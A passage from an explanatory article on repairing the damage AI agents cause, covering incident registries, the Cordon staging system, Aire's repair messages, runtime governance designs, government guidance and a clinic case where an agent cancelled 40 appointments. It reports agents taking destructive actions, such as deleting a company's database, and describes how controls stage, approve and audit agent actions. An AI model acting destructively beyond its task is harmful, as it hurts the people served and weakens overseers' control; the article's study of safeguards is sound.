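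*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection, with 487 records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses. In 92 of them, an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The registry has a field for remediation, but the analysis covers whether harm occurred, not how much of it anyone repaired. Kumar and colleagues also compare four broader collections, from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, AIAAIC and MIT. Their main fields include type of harm, severity and sector, but not whether the damage was fully repaired.

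Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry can't provide failure rates, because it doesn't include all the times agents ran without incident. A collection of recovery outcomes would have the same problem, and it would also need to date each outcome. On the Saturday after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, an entry would have listed three months of reservations as lost, but by Monday it would have listed them as recovered. Most of the reports that Yan studied end once the user has found a workaround, so they can't show whether the damage was later repaired or more was found.

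## What would make an undo complete, and what does it cost?

Staging makes a complete undo easy by delaying an effect before anyone sees it, as Gmail's Undo Send does for a single email. But an agent's task can combine file edits, database changes and messages, and some mistakes are visible only when someone reviews all of these effects together.

### Holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that stages everything an agent does in a task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a service outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

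The program, also called Cordon, works as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call before the call takes effect and links it to the current task.
2. It applies local changes, such as file edits, to a separate copy of the workspace. The agent can see these edits and build on them, but nobody else can.
3. It puts outside actions, such as messages, into an outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content and the earlier results that went into it.
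4. It checks the edits and the waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's rules. Some actions also need a person's approval.
5. If everything passes, it copies the edits into the real workspace and releases the actions. Otherwise it discards both.

In the outage example, Cordon can trace the outbox entry back through the summary to the logs, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

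Cordon can roll back only what it still holds. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon keeps a record of it for auditors and for anyone who has to compensate for its effects. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This prevents some duplicate payments, but Cordon might not recognise a repeat request if a restored agent gives it a new reference number.

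Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks they had constructed, such as ones that leaked a secret or deleted many files. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage, while Cordon stopped all 45.

The comparison probably favours Cordon, because each task faced only one of nine types of existing defence, and a company would normally combine several. The researchers also built the tasks around kinds of harm that Cordon has rules for, and a misread instruction like the clinic's wasn't among them.

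In a separate test, they compared ways of undoing a failed step on local files, with 15 trials for each method.

| Method | Differences left after the undo (median) | Trials in which the task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 |

The first two Git methods left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. The third removed those files but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon's undo took about 4 milliseconds because it only had to discard its separate copy.

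Cordon works only for tools whose effects it can observe. If a plugin sends its own messages without declaring them, they never enter the outbox. Cordon either blocks such tools or records that they acted outside its control.

### What waiting costs

On the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when all of Cordon's approval requests were granted. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the risky ones were refused, because the agent stopped sooner. Preset policies gave these answers, and a person reading each request could take minutes. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They completed 90 percent of one set with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and all of the other set in both cases.

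Staging delays correct actions as well as mistakes. If a clinic holds every cancellation for 20 minutes and 1 percent of them are wrong, it delays 99 correct cancellations for every wrong one, by a total of 33 hours. Most of that delay is harmless if the appointments are next month. But a patient due in 15 minutes would arrive before the cancellation took effect.

Delaying an action can also hide the evidence of a mistake. People often notice an error because of its effects, for instance when a patient phones to ask why the clinic cancelled an appointment. If the cancellation texts are still in an outbox, nobody phones. Gmail's Undo Send delay works because the sender is usually still at the screen and may spot the error unprompted. When an agent acts alone, a delay may only postpone the damage unless the action is checked before it takes effect.

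Some tasks can't continue until an outside action has produced a real reply. An agent may need a hotel's confirmation number to arrange an airport transfer, but it can't get one while the booking request is held in an outbox. The agent's software could check and release the hotel booking first, but then, as in a saga, the booking will already have been made if a later step fails.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) addresses a similar problem with Aire, a system that repairs web services after an attack or a mistake by rerunning the affected requests. If a rerun needs an answer from another service, Aire gives the program a time-out error instead of waiting, finishes the repair, and repairs the result again when the real answer arrives.

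Returning a false time-out works because web programs have to handle time-outs anyway. It seems less suitable for staging an agent's actions, because the agent might respond by booking a second hotel.

### Recording who received the result

Once a system releases an effect, a correction can reach only the recipients that somebody can find, so the system needs a list of who they are, what they received and how to contact them. Cordon's outbox holds the destinations of the messages it sends, but it doesn't list the people or programs that later read a shared record.

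When one service sends a request to another under Aire, the two exchange identifiers for the request and the response, and each stores the one it will need for a later repair. The requesting service also supplies an address where it accepts corrections. If a response turns out to be wrong, the service that gave it can then look up who received it.

The list of recipients should also be stored outside the system that the undo restores, so that the undo doesn't erase it. The clinic's restore deleted the nine new bookings, and with them the table's record of who had been promised a slot.

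Keeping such records takes computing power and storage. With Aire running, a busy question-and-answer site handled about 19 percent fewer requests per second when people were reading and 30 percent fewer when they were posting. The logs grew by 8 gigabytes a day for reading and 12 for posting. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a year of logs would fit on a 3-terabyte disk, which is right for reading, but posting would need about 4.4 terabytes.

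The logs can also hold private data. Aire stores past requests and responses, which at a clinic could include patients' messages. Deleting old logs protects privacy but, as with Retro, makes it impossible to repair anything from the period they covered. A clinic could instead keep only a phone number and a message number for each text. That would be enough to send a correction but not to rerun any work, and the phone numbers alone would still reveal who the patients are.

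### Approving the repair along with the action

Even with a full list of recipients, an agent may have no method or permission to repair what it did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes settling the repair method and the permission to use it when the agent gets permission to act. One "plane", or layer, decides what the agent may do, and the other four enforce that decision through the organisation's networks, identity systems, computers and data stores.

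The design requires the agent's software to save a checkpoint just before each action takes effect and to list the outside effects since that checkpoint. Permission for an action with side effects must include a compensating action. Policy writers classify actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation.

Permission to act also covers the compensation if the condition that justified the action later stops being true. This could help an agent that shared a confidential document and lost access to it before removing the public link. However, every permission in the design expires, and an expired one is never valid. If a mistake comes to light after that, somebody would presumably have to grant a new permission before the agent could repair it.

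Tallam writes that the gap between the design and current systems is widest for rollback. Workflow programs such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda can run sagas, but many outside services offer no way to reverse what an agent did there. Checkpoints take more time and storage as an agent's context grows. If several agents are changing the same data, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others, and Tallam leaves open how to detect conflicts between agents.

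Labelling an email as non-compensable doesn't make it easier to take back. Tallam acknowledges that the classification leaves this problem to whoever writes the policy.

Tallam tested the part that makes decisions, using simulated versions of the agent and the four other planes. Each decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible compared with an agent action that takes a tenth of a second or more. The tests don't show whether compensation would work with real services.

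Tallam's results on detecting deleted log entries matter for any list of recipients. The log links each entry to the one before it, so a missing entry leaves a visible break. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one entry, these breaks revealed 88.2 percent of the deletions. They missed those at the end of the log, where no later entry pointed to the missing one. Keeping a separate record of the latest entry as well revealed every deletion.

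### Sending the correction after the mistake

Aire sends corrections along the paths the mistake took. Chandra and colleagues tested it on a login service, the question-and-answer site Askbot and the code-sharing site Dpaste. In their scenario, an administrator accidentally switches on a setting that makes the login service confirm any email address. An attacker uses this setting to join Askbot as someone else and posts a question containing code, which Askbot automatically copies to Dpaste.

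To start the repair, the administrator tells Aire to delete the request that changed the setting. The login service repeats the email check, which now fails, and sends Askbot the corrected answer. Askbot removes the false registration and the question, then sends Dpaste a request to delete the code. In the experiment, Askbot had to repeat 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took 84 seconds. The prototype can't serve users during a repair, so the site would have been unavailable for that long.

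Chandra and colleagues argue that such repairs eventually reach every affected service. Suppose we list the messages that the mistake affected, in the order they arrived. The first is the mistake itself, and removing it corrects its recipient's state up to that moment. The sender of the second message had received no other wrong messages by then, so rerunning the sender produces the correct version of that message. The same reasoning applies to each later message, up to the present.

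This argument depends on every service being reachable and accepting the repair. The process also ends only if reruns don't keep changing messages that came before the point under repair. Aire ensures this by recording unpredictable inputs, such as random values, and reusing them. For an AI agent, that would mean saving the model's replies and reusing them up to the point where the model's input changed.

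Aire did less for the people who had seen the question. It couldn't correct the pages in readers' browsers, because browsers don't provide an address to send corrections to. Askbot had also sent the question to its users in a daily email. Aire gave the administrator a corrected version and left them to decide whether to email the users again.

Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's personal data under the regulation to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The organisation must also name the recipients if the person asks. This duty covers recipients whose records no software could correct automatically, such as an insurer with paper files. But the exception is most likely to apply when data has spread widely, which is also when a correction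 is most needed.

Package registries can correct a mistake without knowing who received it. Other people's tools find the retraction notice for a Go library when they check for it, so nobody has to keep a list of recipients. But the notice doesn't reach anyone who never checks.

| Scheme | How the correction travels | What it can leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 19 | The organisation tells each recipient | Decisions that recipients have already made, and mistakes that don't involve personal data |
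| Retracted Go version | Tools find the notice when they check | Programs that still use the version, and any password inside it |
| Aire | Services send each other repair messages | Leaked secrets, people's decisions, and services that don't run Aire |

### Recipients who refuse

A service has good reason to refuse some repairs, because an attacker could request one to change old records. Aire lets each service set its own rules for which repairs to accept. In the experiments, a service accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request.

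Chandra and colleagues tried a repair after a user's access to one spreadsheet service had expired. That service refused the repair, while the others went ahead. Aire queued the refused repair and showed it to the user at the next login, and it went through once the user renewed the access. They got a similar result when a service was offline.

This solves the problem when a recipient can't verify a request, but not when it doesn't want to comply. A supplier that has started making parts for a mistaken order may reasonably refuse to cancel it without payment. Undoing the order then requires negotiation, and the cost depends on how much work the supplier has already done.

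### What governments recommend

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a rollback mechanism to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours" when an agent becomes unpredictable. This could stop the agent from making more mistakes, but it doesn't repair the ones it has already made.

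The guidance also recommends "auditing and reversibility following task execution", but doesn't specify which effects an undo must cover. It advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. None of these recommendations includes telling the recipients of a mistake about it.

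The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out a clinic's appointment book. They also recommend comprehensive logs and human approval before anyone deletes them. An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide how long to keep the private data in those logs.

Singapore has a similar framework, which its digital ministry announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA, the government body that developed it, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Like the Australian-led guidance, this relies on somebody recognising such actions in advance.

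IMDA also recommends regular audits of human oversight, because people can come to trust an automated system too much. A visible undo button could make this worse by making people less careful about what they approve. Suppose an average mistake costs €200, and an undo with corrections reduces that to €50. Mistakes would have to become four times as common to cancel the benefit. If the undo restores only the record and reduces the cost to €150, a one-third increase in mistakes would cancel it.

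Both undos might have the same button, so users can't tell how careful they still need to be. A more informative button would list what it can't reverse, such as "Restore 40 appointments (40 texts already sent)".

### Back at the clinic

| Loss at the clinic | Staging, if a check catches the mistake | Resetting only the 40 appointments | Sending corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 patients have a text telling them to stay at home | Prevented | Not repaired | Repaired for those who read the correction in time |
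| 6 patients booked elsewhere | Prevented | Not repaired | They can choose to come back |
| 9 slots are double-booked | Prevented | Staff see the clash | Staff can offer other times |
| 3 allergy notes are gone | Prevented, because nobody needs to restore anything | Prevented | Not repaired |

Staging could have prevented every loss, but only if a check had caught the mistake. One of Cordon's rules blocks a task that deletes more than a set number of files. A similar limit on cancellations would have stopped a batch of 40 without checking what the instruction meant, but it would have missed a mistake that cancelled only one.

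A record of the recipients would have let the clinic contact all 40 patients and the 9 people from the waiting list at 09:20, instead of finding out about the double bookings at the front desk. The record would not have prevented anything by itself.

Even if everyone read the correction immediately, the clinic would not have enough appointments. If the six patients who booked elsewhere stay away, there are 34 original patients and 9 new ones for 40 slots, so at least 3 people have to come at another time. If the correction persuades all six to return, the shortage rises to 9. The clinic could cover the shortage by adding 3 to 9 appointments, which at 15 minutes each would take 45 minutes to two and a quarter hours of a doctor's time.
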